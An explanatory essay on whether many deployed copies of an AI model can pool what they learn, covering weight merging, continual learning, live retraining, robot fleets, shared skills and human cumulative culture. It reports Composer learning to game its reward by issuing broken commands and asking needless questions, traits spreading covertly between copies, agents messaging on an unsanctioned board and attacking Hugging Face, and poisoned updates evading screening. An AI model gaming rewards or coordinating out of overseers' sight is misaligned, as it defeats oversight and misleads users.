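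Training models longer before merging them can make the merged model worse. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that training specialized image models for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their own accuracy from 88.4 to 90.0 percent. But when they were merged using common methods, the resulting models were about 3 percent less accurate than those made from the models trained for 256 steps. This is a problem for the idea that copies could spend a year mastering different jobs and then merge, because the merged model may keep less of what each copy learned if they train separately for longer.

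### Dilution and interference

Suppose one of 10,000 copies learns something useful and the others learn nothing relevant. Plain averaging keeps one ten-thousandth of that copy's change, which is probably too little to affect what the model does. Merging every night would help little. Even if the copy relearned the lesson each day, the shared model would close one ten-thousandth of the remaining gap each night and take about 6,900 nights, or 19 years, to close half of the original gap.

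Adding every change in full preserves the rare lesson but exaggerates the common ones. In the one-weight example, A moves from 0 to 2 and B from 0 to 1. Adding both changes gives w = 3, and the total squared error rises to 17. If 10,000 copies all learned the same thing, the sum would be 10,000 times too large. No single scaling factor λ suits both kinds of lesson, because the rare one needs λ = 1 and the common one needs λ = 1/10,000.

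Even unrelated lessons can interfere when the developer adds them. Imagine N changes of equal size that point in random directions among D independent ones. Each of the others pushes along a given lesson's direction by about 1/√D of its size, sometimes helping and sometimes hurting. Together they produce a disturbance of roughly

√((N − 1)/D)

relative to the lesson itself. If a model with a trillion weights really had a trillion independent directions, 10,000 changes would disturb one another by only about a hundredth of a percent. With 10,000 directions, the disturbance would be as large as the lesson.

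Evidence from adapters suggests that D can be small. In *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, performance peaked when the number of adapters was close to the number of independent directions that accounted for most of their variation. Adapters are designed to have few directions, so D may be larger for full-sized changes.

The TIES method of choosing signs helps only in some cases. If no other copy has changed the same weights, a rare change survives in full, because the method leaves zeros out of the average. But training changes nearly every weight slightly, and among 10,000 copies many of these changes would be large enough to survive the trimming. The rare change would then be averaged with unrelated ones or outvoted on its sign.

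### Learning one lesson after another

A developer could avoid merging by training one model on each copy's experience in turn, but this risks catastrophic forgetting. In the one-weight model, training on A's example moves w to 2. Training on B's then moves it to 1, the same value it would have reached without A's example. A network stores different skills in overlapping weights, and the new data contains no information about which weights the old skills need. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, researchers first described the problem in 1989.

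One remedy is to penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the example, a penalty that matches how strongly A's error depends on w stops w at exactly 1.2, the joint learner's answer. Merging and learning in sequence therefore need the same missing information, which is how much each weight matters to each lesson. In real networks the penalty is only approximate, and according to the essay it tends to fail in harder settings.

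Replay, which mixes some old data with the new, is simpler and usually works better. The essay cites work that combined replay of a small fraction of the old data with raising and then lowering the size of the training steps. This matched full retraining on the old and new data together for models with up to 10 billion weights. Reinforcement learning also seems to cause less forgetting than training on someone else's examples, apparently because it changes the model's behavior less.

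Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025) say in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* that large models may be less prone to forgetting. They distinguish forgetting from a model getting worse because the world changes while its weights stay the same. Replaying too much old data could slow the learning needed to fix the second problem.

A third remedy is to give each task its own weights. In 2023, USC Viterbi, the engineering school at the University of Southern California, reported an experiment in which each of 102 agents learned one image task, such as identifying flowers or diagnosing chest X-rays, and then shared what it had learned with the rest. Every agent could then do all 102 tasks, and the process took about 1/101 of the time one agent would have needed to learn them in sequence. All the agents used the same fixed network, and each trained only a small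 module for its own task. They exchanged these modules without merging them, so learning one task couldn't interfere with another.

This is nearly perfect pooling, but a model with 102 modules has to recognize which task it faces before it can use the right one. That is easier for flowers and X-rays than for a customer's question that involves law, accounting and the history of one company. Modules also don't automatically combine into new skills. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open question how an agent would find what is relevant to it among the things millions of other agents had learned.

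### Why a shared starting point matters

Copies of one model are easier to combine than unrelated models because they start with the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits, giving each network a different set of 600 examples. When the two networks started with different random weights, averaging their weights produced a network that performed terribly. When they started with the same random weights, the averaged network did much better on the full set of digits than either network alone.

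Different networks can do the same thing with incompatible weights. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by u and then by v returns the input unchanged when u = v = 1 and when u = v = −1. Averaging the two sets of weights gives u = v = 0, so the output is always zero. Large networks have a vast number of equivalent arrangements, since swapping internal units along with their connections also leaves the output unchanged. *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression* (2026) notes that researchers can sometimes make unrelated networks compatible by matching up their units first.

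Models that descend from the same trained model usually don't need this. Horoi and colleagues explain that such models tend to stay in the same basin, a region of weights with low loss, so a straight line between them doesn't cross a region where the model works badly. This property is called linear mode connectivity. It makes averaging unlikely to ruin the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the average keeps what each copy learned. The merged adapters described above shared a base model and still lost most of their new skills.

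Starting from the same model also affects what copies can learn from each other's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After training on these numbers, another copy of the original model named owls as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, although the numbers had nothing to do with animals. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built on different base models.

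A short calculation explains why the starting weights matter. Let δ be the change in the first model's weights, and let J describe how the outputs on some data respond to small changes in the weights. The first model's outputs then differ from the original's by about Jδ. If a second copy trains to imitate them, its first step is proportional to JᵀJδ (where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped). The overlap between this step and δ is

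δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

which can't be negative. The second copy therefore never moves away from the first one's new weights, and usually moves toward them, whatever the data is about. With different starting weights, there is no reason to expect this.

Copies of one model can pass on more than the visible content of the data they share. This may help them learn from each other, but a developer could inspect that data, find nothing wrong and still spread a harmful trait.

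### Merging or retraining

Retraining on the pooled data avoids most of these problems. Researchers generally treat training on all the tasks together as the upper limit for continual learning and merging. A jointly trained model can use context to resolve apparent conflicts between lessons, and the developer can repeat a rare lesson until the model learns it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, merging came close to joint training with negligible computation, but they merged only nine related experts.

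For a large developer, the computation may not be a great obstacle. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model with a trillion weights each bring back a million tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, training once on all the tokens takes 6 × 10²² operations. A thousand chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations per second could finish in about 17 hours at full speed. Replay and choosing which records to use would add to this, but a company able to run 10,000 copies of such a model could probably afford it every day.

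Merging is most attractive when the data can't leave the place where a copy works, such as a hospital or a bank, but even then it doesn't fully protect privacy. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update to a very simple text model can reveal exactly which words a person typed, although updates to more complex models are harder to read. A provider would also need to screen the updates it received. The Covenant project checked whether a participant's update lowered the loss on sample data, but a malicious change could pass that test if it did harm only in rare situations.

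No experiment has yet combined large numbers of copies, long separation and very different work, the conditions that matter most for deployed copies. A developer could run one by placing 1,000 copies of a model in different jobs for three months and recording what they did. It could then train on the same records in three ways, using the same amount of computation for each. The first would train each copy separately and merge them all once at the end, the second would merge them after each day's records, and the third would train a single model on all the records with some replay of older data.

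The developer would test every job separately, along with the model's older abilities. It would also plant some facts in the records of only one copy and others in the records of 10 or 100. If S is the starting model's score on a lesson, M the merged model's and J the jointly trained model's, then merging has recovered a fraction

(M − S)/(J − S)

of what joint training gained. Repeating the experiment with 10 and 100 copies would show how this fraction changes with scale. If it stayed close to 1 for lessons that only one copy had learned, copies could pool long periods of separate learning much as Hinton describes. If it fell toward zero as copies were added, developers would have to collect what the copies experienced and train on it together.

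## How much do deployed copies have to teach one another?

Pooling is worthwhile only if copies learn something that others can use. As of late 2026, a few products retrain a model on its users' behavior every day or every few hours, and other systems let copies share written notes. Controlled tests suggest sharing usually helps, but often only modestly, and much less when a copy already has relevant experience. Whether the gains would continue with millions of copies depends on how many useful lessons are too rare for a smaller group to encounter.

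### Models retrained on live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has one of the fastest systems for learning from users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company uses reinforcement learning to train the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step, and users make about 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

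In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of success. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the number of requests was similar, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). Tab seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but much narrower than learning a job.

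Cursor now does something similar with Composer, its agent for longer programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens from user interactions into rewards and tests the new weights before releasing them. In a comparison run on live users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. Gains of this size could add up over many cycles, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles produced these.

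Tencent Cloud improved a code-completion tool by more. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits until a programmer has finished with a section of a file, then trains the model on the finished code as the answer it should have given. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Users outside the company accepted 37.6 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for a version without this training. Much of what the model learned from one company's programmers was therefore useful elsewhere, which is evidence against the view that workplace lessons are mostly local, at least in programming.

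The tool needed little of the available experience. More than 10,000 people used it each day, averaging 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million in total. The main training set had 50,000 examples, less than 2 percent of one day's requests. Its size stayed fixed while the developers improved how they selected and cleaned the examples, so the five-month gain doesn't show what additional users contributed. In a separate test on Python, increasing the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples did make the model's output more similar to real code. But the model was small, with about 7 billion weights, and a leading model might have less to learn from the same programmers.

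Online services also update models that suggest what a user might want to ask or buy. *AIGQ* (2026) reports a ten-day test on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, in which daily updates increased how often people clicked on suggested searches. *InitGen* (2026) describes daily updates to a model that suggests questions users might ask an assistant. Like Tab, these systems make huge numbers of small predictions and get user feedback on them almost immediately.

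General-purpose chatbots rarely get such clear feedback. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that developers will first use new weight-updating methods where they can compute an update offline and share it among many users, which avoids the cost of running separate weights for each user.

### Robot fleets

Experiments with robots show more clearly how learning depends on the number of copies. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared model on the experience of 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. After a few hours of operation, the model succeeded in 95 percent of attempts on average. They argue that any one robot encounters only a small part of what the whole fleet encounters, especially when failures are rare.

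*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) varied the size of the fleet while keeping each robot's collection time the same. In the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the starting model succeeded in 79.2 percent of trials. Learning from 16 robots raised this to 86.7 percent, and learning from 96 raised it to 98.3 percent, cutting failures in 120 trials from 16 to 2. The researchers tested the model on two robots that had contributed no data, so the improvement carried over to other robots of the same type.

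With a smaller fleet of eight robots, the model's success rate fell below its starting level on both phone packing and stool assembly, perhaps because the robots' successes covered too few of the situations in which the model failed. After a failure, the system found successful attempts that resembled the moments just before the failure and trained more heavily on them. Without this step, the success rate on phone packing with 16 robots was only 64.2 percent.

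Bigger fleets also collected more data, so the experiment can't show whether 96 robots teach a model more than 16 robots running six times as long. All the robots in a fleet practiced the same task, and people reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure. Copies working for customers would face more varied problems and get much less human help.

### Shared notes and skills

Agents can share what they learn as skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers records from many users' agents and compares successful and failed uses of each skill. A model then proposes changes to the skill. At night, the system tries the old and new versions on recent tasks and distributes the new one only if it works better. In a six-day simulation with eight users, the system improved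 the performance of the model Qwen3-Max. Ma and colleagues argue that one user's records rarely show whether a fix would help others.

Copies can also exchange findings while working on the same problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in groups whose members could message one another. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and researchers passed insights between groups. OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent, so the success doesn't show how much the messages contributed. Anthropic tested teams of 1 to 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks and found that larger teams scored higher, with diminishing returns.

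Some of this sharing crosses organizations. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hosts spaces where different users' agents coordinate on a shared message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). During a test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

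*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao et al., 2026) measured the benefit of sharing by simulating 20 users whose agents performed tasks on websites. Some agents could read lessons only from their own user's past tasks, while others could also read lessons from other users' tasks. The researchers then divided the same past tasks among the users in different ways, changing how often an agent already had experience with the website it needed.

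| Test tasks on a website the user's agent already knew | Gain from sharing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.10 |
| 50% | 1.30 |
| 99% | −0.13 |

Sharing helped an agent only when it supplied experience the agent lacked. Copies that do similar work therefore soon run out of things to teach one another, but a copy starting an unfamiliar job can still benefit from their notes.

The notes also have to be good. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that people prepared in advance raised agents' success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points. But the agents wrote these skills before anyone had attempted the tasks, so the skills contained no lessons from experience. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found that self-written skills helped, though less than human-written ones.

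A large library also makes it harder to find the right skill. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude completed 55.4 percent of tasks when the researchers told it to load all the relevant skills, but 51.2 percent when it chose which to load. It did even worse when they added distracting skills from a collection of 34,000. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* that a small team with a good memory system could outperform a larger one.

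### Rare lessons and small differences

The strongest argument for having many copies is that some lessons are too rare for a few copies to learn. Suppose a useful lesson arises once in 10,000 copy-months, where a copy-month is a month of work by one copy. One copy would wait 10,000 months on average, or about 833 years. If 10,000 copies work independently, the chance that at least one of them encounters the lesson within a month is

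1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

Over three months, the chance is 95 percent.

But a copy that receives the lesson will also need it only once in 833 years on average. Sharing one such lesson matters mainly if the mistake it prevents is very harmful, such as prescribing a dangerous combination of drugs. Sharing is much more useful if there are many rare lessons. If there were a million lessons this rare, a copy would need one about 100 times a month, and almost every time it would be one the copy had never encountered.

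By pooling their results, many copies can also detect small differences in how well two approaches work in common situations. Suppose one way of answering customers works 50 percent of the time and another works 51 percent. A standard statistical test would need about 39,000 trials of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. One copy serving 100 customers a month would take 65 years to complete the trials, while 10,000 such copies would take less than three days. The improvements to Composer are roughly this size, so they would be hard to measure in a system with few users.

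These calculations assume that the copies notice lessons independently. But copies of one model may overlook the same things, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents that talk to one another can converge on the same answers. So 10,000 copies may learn less than calculated.

### What the millionth copy adds

Now suppose that there are many lessons and that lesson i arises pᵢ times per copy-month. In one month, N copies will find on average

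Σ (1 − e^(−Npᵢ))

different lessons, where Σ means adding up over all the lessons. If N is large, one more copy adds about

Σ pᵢe^(−Npᵢ)

new ones. The same expression gives the number of unfamiliar situations that a copy would face in the next month, even if it had learned everything the others had found. When extra copies stop finding anything new, there is therefore little left for any copy to learn in that job.

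Suppose a job has 100 common lessons, each arising once per copy-month; 10,000 uncommon ones, each arising once per 1,000 copy-months; and a million rare ones, each arising once per million copy-months. The table shows what copies would learn in one month of work.

| Copies | Different lessons found | New lessons from one more copy | The same, if the rare lessons didn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,152 | 10 | 9 |
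| 10,000 | 20,050 | 0.99 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 642,221 | 0.37 | 0 |

Copies beyond the first 10,000 would add almost nothing except rare lessons, but there are enough of these that even the millionth copy finds a new one about every three months. Each new lesson would come up about once a month across a million copies, so the provider might value it even though a typical customer would never notice.

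Real jobs probably have a smoother range of lessons. Suppose the r-th most common lesson arises with a frequency proportional to r^(−a), with a greater than 1. With N copies running, the number of new lessons one more copy adds is proportional to N^(−(1 − 1/a)). If a is 1.1, so that rare lessons make up a large share of the total, the millionth copy adds about 53 percent as much as the thousandth. If a is 2, it adds about 3 percent as much. If each lesson is instead rarer than the one before it by a fixed proportion, the millionth copy adds 0.1 percent as much. A power law of the kind Patel suggested, with errors halving for every tenfold increase in copies, would correspond to an a of around 1.4.

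If lessons remain true, a smaller group of copies can make up for its size by working longer. A thousand copies working for 1,000 months do as many total months of work as a million copies working for one. But a lesson about a new type of fraud or a bug in the latest software may be out of date within weeks. Only a large group is likely to learn rare lessons of this kind while they are still useful.

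### Private data

A developer also needs permission to use what its copies encounter. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all excluded business customers' data from training by default. For consumers, OpenAI could train on conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out. Anthropic asked individual Claude users whether to allow training, and could keep the data of those who agreed for up to five years. Google could use conversations from its consumer Gemini app unless the user turned off a setting.

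These rules give developers much better access to personal conversations than to the workplaces where Patel expects most of the learning to happen. If only a random tenth of the 10,000 copies in the earlier example could contribute, the chance of finding the rare lesson within a month would fall from 63 percent to about 10 percent. The loss would be worse if every hospital refused to contribute, because lessons that arise only in hospitals would never reach the developer, however many other copies it ran.

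Firms can still pool lessons among their own copies. Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* that Microsoft's Foundry service lets a customer's experts rate and comment on records of its agents' work. Customers can also use reinforcement learning to retrain some models on their own data.

Another approach is to remove private details before sharing. *XferAgent* (2026) describes agents that share general lessons but not the original tasks, and reports better results than methods in which each agent relies on its own memory. The method offers no formal guarantee of privacy. Rare lessons are especially hard to anonymize, because a situation that only one customer has faced may identify that customer.

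A formal guarantee could prevent a model from learning such lessons at all. The standard one, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of training. In its basic form, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the data as without it, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For example, if a model trained without a certain customer's records would have a 1 percent chance of knowing some lesson, then with an ε of 1, adding those records could raise the chance to at most 2.7 percent. The model can still learn lessons that appear in many customers' records.

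### Missing feedback and false lessons

Even with permission, a developer often can't tell whether a copy acted correctly. Users usually respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, feedback will become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge the finished work. If copies learn the outcome of only one case in ten, and a useful case arises once in 10,000 copy-months, they can learn from such a case only once in 100,000 copy-months.

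A user's approval can be misleading too. Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer's final code may be a temporary workaround, so a model trained on it could learn bad habits. Composer learned two from flaws in its reward. The training system at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. The company noticed both habits and changed the reward, but when all users receive the same weights, a new habit can reach everyone within hours.

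Shared notes can also spread errors. Hu and colleagues replaced correct demonstrations with agents' own, less reliable attempts. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points for agents with shared lessons and by 1.5 points for those with only their own. The shared lessons usually concerned the same website as the task, which may be why their quality mattered more. In another test, agents that could see other users' preferences sometimes followed them by mistake, even though the preferences were labeled by user.

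Adding copies increases false lessons in the same proportion as true ones. If each copy contributes ten true lessons and one false one, 10,000 copies contribute 100,000 true lessons and 10,000 false ones. Each copy then receives thousands of false lessons instead of one.

A developer could require several copies to report a lesson before accepting it. This would remove many accidental errors but delay the rare lessons that make running many copies valuable. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies have a 63 percent chance of encountering the lesson at least once in a month but only an 8 percent chance of encountering it at least three times. Agreement is also weak evidence if the copies tend to make the same mistakes, and an attacker could fake it by opening many accounts.

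Testing each lesson before sharing it, as SkillClaw does, avoids relying on a vote. But a planted instruction, like a malicious weight update, could pass if none of the tests triggered it. Releasing an update to a few copies first can also miss a problem that is rarely triggered. If the update causes harm once in 10,000 copy-months, running it on 100 copies for a day has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of revealing the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) notes that shared libraries therefore need control over what spreads, as well as good updates. Bad lessons are easier to remove from text, where a developer can delete the note. To remove one from a model's weights, the developer may have to return to an earlier version and repeat the later training without it.

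### Measuring the gain from more copies

A developer could measure the value of additional copies by extending the hospital test described earlier to records from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies. It should run the test in two ways. In one, every copy would contribute a month of work, so larger groups would supply more data, as in the robot experiment. In the other, the total amount of data would be the same for every group size. If the model improved with more copies even when the total stayed the same, the variety of their experience would be valuable in itself. If it improved only when the total grew, a few copies working longer might do just as well.

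The developer could also estimate what more copies would find without training anything. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the number of things that have appeared exactly once. If F is the number of lessons that appear exactly once in N copy-months of records, another copy-month should bring about

F/N

new ones. In the earlier table, 10,000 copies would record about 9,900 lessons exactly once in a month, which gives the correct answer of 0.99.

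This method requires a reliable way to tell when two records contain the same lesson. False lessons could also inflate the estimate, because a copy's random mistake may appear only once, as a genuine but rare lesson can. The developer would have to take a sample of the lessons that appeared once and test whether they help other copies. If only half of them did, the developer should halve the estimate.

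## How does pooling compare with learning in human groups?

Human groups also build up knowledge that no member could have produced alone. They lose some of it whenever one person learns from another, a loss that copies of a model can avoid. But people differ in ways that help a group find new ideas and notice mistakes, and identical copies have much less of this variety.

### How people build on one another's skills

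The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich (2004) uses this as an example of a skill that is hard to work out alone. People learned it from others, a few happened to improve it, and the next learners copied the improvements. Researchers call this cumulative culture.

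Henrich built a simple model of it. In a group of N learners, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that expert, but a few end up better through luck or experiment, and everyone then copies the new expert. In each round, the group's average skill changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, β measures how much learners' results vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the group's size. The formula subtracts a loss from a gain. The gain is β ln N, which is how far the best of N people is above the group's mean, on average, with the probability curve that Henrich uses. The loss is α − 0.577β, which is how far the average learner then falls short of that person.

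The group keeps its skill at a constant level when

N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. A group needs about 83 learners to maintain a skill with a ratio of 5, about 616 for a ratio of 7, and about 4,550 for a ratio of 9. Large groups can therefore maintain skills that small groups would gradually lose.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians had such simple technology when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

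If isolation reduced the number of people learning from one another from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 8 would go from improving by 0.87β per round to declining by about 0.5β. A skill with a ratio of 5 would keep improving, though more slowly. Henrich thinks the archaeological record fits this pattern, since Tasmanian stone tools became slightly finer while bone tools disappeared around 3,500 years ago. The cold climate doesn't seem to explain the loss, because the Fuegians had nets, bows and barbed spears in a similar climate.

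Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They argue that bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making harder things, such as woven baskets and seaworthy canoes. Vaesen and colleagues also point out that people often learn from their parents or copy whatever is most common, which can weaken or remove the effect of group size. Of eight studies that compared population size with other explanations, such as environmental risk, six found no effect of population size.

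In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people need to copy experts only some of the time. If people copy experts a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the group size needed to maintain it stays the same. They also argue that most of the negative studies counted the wrong people, because the relevant number is how many people share information, which can be far more than the population of one society. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

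The model's logic has held up better than its application to Tasmania. Vaesen himself had found in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that Henrich's result largely survived a different assumption about how skill varies. The model's assumption that everyone can find and copy the best performer is more realistic for AI than for hunters, because a developer with a reliable test of skill can send the best copy's weights to all the others.

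### What exact copying changes

Henrich notes that α and β would both be zero if learners reproduced a skill perfectly. He was writing about people, so applying the formula to copies of an AI model is an inference. It suggests that the average skill of identical copies would stay the same however many there were. Copying would never lose a skill, and even a single stored file would preserve everything, but copying would never improve a skill either, because people in Henrich's model improve only when some of them deviate usefully from the expert.

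Copies would therefore have to get their variation from different experience. Suppose that a month of work makes some copies better and others worse, with no change on average, and that γ measures the spread of the results in the way β does for people. If the developer then sends the best copy's weights to all the others, average skill rises by

γ ln N

each month. With 83 copies, the gain is 4.4γ, whereas 83 people learning a skill with a ratio of 5 would only stay at their current level. With 10,000, the gain is 9.2γ for copies and 4.8β for people. If γ and β are equal, exact copying nearly doubles the rate of improvement in the large group, and in the small one it makes the difference between improving and standing still. But if all the copies do the same work and draw the same conclusions from it, γ is zero and the advantage disappears.

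This calculation probably understates the value of pooling, because training one model on many copies' records could combine what they all learned instead of keeping only the best copy's lessons.

Human organizations can forget what they have learned. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), Darr, Argote and Epple studied 36 pizza stores owned by ten franchisees. The stores' costs per pizza fell as they gained experience, but the knowledge behind these savings faded quickly. Experience at one store helped other stores with the same owner but did not measurably help stores with different owners.

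Saved weights don't degrade, so a company using AI could keep what its best store had learned even after the staff there left. But competing owners would still have reason to keep their methods private.

### Bigger groups and better-connected groups

Experiments can separate the effect of group size from other causes, which is hard to do with historical evidence. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that in 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched a video showing how to make a virtual arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. They then had 15 attempts at drawing one of these tools, and after each attempt they could spend 40 seconds studying a teammate's method. According to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*, groups of 8 and 16 were best at keeping both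 tools in use, and the quality of the tools rose with group size.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse relative to what they would expect from that number of people. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a student working alone would have had about a 20 percent chance of making nets at the end. At that rate, at least one person would be making nets in 36 percent of groups of two and 97 percent of groups of 16. Larger groups may therefore have succeeded simply because they had more people, without anyone becoming more skilled. Derex and colleagues accept this explanation because they expect group size to matter mainly in this way.

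A model doesn't need many copies to preserve a skill, but making more attempts at something new still helps, as long as the attempts differ.

More sharing within a group can reduce those differences. In Derex and Boyd (2016), *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, students mixed ingredients to find a cure for a virtual virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, there were 144 students. They worked in groups of six and had 72 attempts each. Useful mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, A and B, and the best cures required the third ingredient from each path.

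In the fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures after each attempt. The partly connected groups were split into three pairs, and each student saw only their partner's mixtures until halfway through the experiment, when students began occasionally visiting other pairs. The table shows how many groups found the ingredients they needed.

| Ingredient found | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
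|---|---|---|
| Third on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Third on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better at first. But students usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed one path. By then, starting again on the other path would have lowered their scores. On average, these groups stopped finding better cures after 35 attempts.

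Separation didn't always work either. In three of the 12 partly connected groups, all three pairs followed the same path, so they had nothing to combine. Three is the number expected by chance if each pair is equally likely to choose either path, because all three pairs will then choose the same one a quarter of the time.

The problem could be much worse for copies of one model. If a model starts on path A 95 percent of the time, three separate teams of copies will all choose that path about 86 percent of the time, and ten teams will all choose it about 60 percent of the time. Keeping copies apart preserves any differences between them but creates few new ones if they start with the same preferences.

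Derex and Boyd warn that small, isolated groups of people tend to lose skills, so the best arrangement in real life is probably between isolation and full connection. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) likewise concludes that an intermediate level of fragmentation is best. Unlike such groups, isolated copies wouldn't lose skills as long as their weights stayed fixed, so a developer could keep them apart for longer. The developer would probably have to combine their results through text or retraining, since averaging weights works poorly after a long separation.

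Separation doesn't help with some hard problems. Derex and Boyd discuss an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts in which people searched a map with many peaks, and better-connected groups did better. Players could jump to any point on the map, so a group on a low peak could leave it in one move. Separation is more useful when each discovery depends on earlier ones and changing direction is hard.

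### When fast sharing leads a group astray

Researchers had seen signs of the same problem in computer models before these experiments. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated agents that copied a neighbor's solution if it was better and otherwise tried a small change to their own. Well-connected networks improved faster at first but ended with worse solutions to complex problems, because the agents all settled on the same good but imperfect answer.

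Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) models scientists who choose between two methods, test the one they think is better and share their results with the scientists they are connected to. Groups with more connections agree sooner but are more likely to agree on the worse method. A few unlucky results can persuade everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

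Sharing results too early can lead every copy to abandon a better method. Suppose an old method works half the time, a new one works 60 percent of the time, and ten copies each try the new method once. There is a 17 percent chance that the new method will work fewer than five times. If the developer then updates every copy on those results, they may all go back to the old method. If each copy instead makes ten attempts before sharing, the chance that fewer than half of all the attempts succeed is about 1.7 percent.

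Large numbers of copies mostly remove this danger for common tasks, where they can detect even small differences between methods. The danger remains for rare situations, where even a large provider may have only a few results, and for methods whose benefits appear slowly.

Another problem arises when a model learns from opinions that it helped to form. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each person starts with one independent piece of evidence, then repeatedly adjusts their beliefs toward those of the people they listen to. An AI system trains on everyone's current beliefs and gives people a combined answer, which influences what they believe next. The paper measures how far the population's final belief is from the ideal result, which is the average of the original evidence.

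They proved that if the AI updates slowly enough, there is a range of ways to weight people's beliefs in training that improves learning across all the kinds of society they considered, but no such range exists if it updates too quickly. A fast system keeps absorbing opinions that already reflect its own earlier answers and the habits of large, closely connected groups. Learning improved even with fast updates when separate systems each learned about one subject from the people who knew it. Replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one subject.

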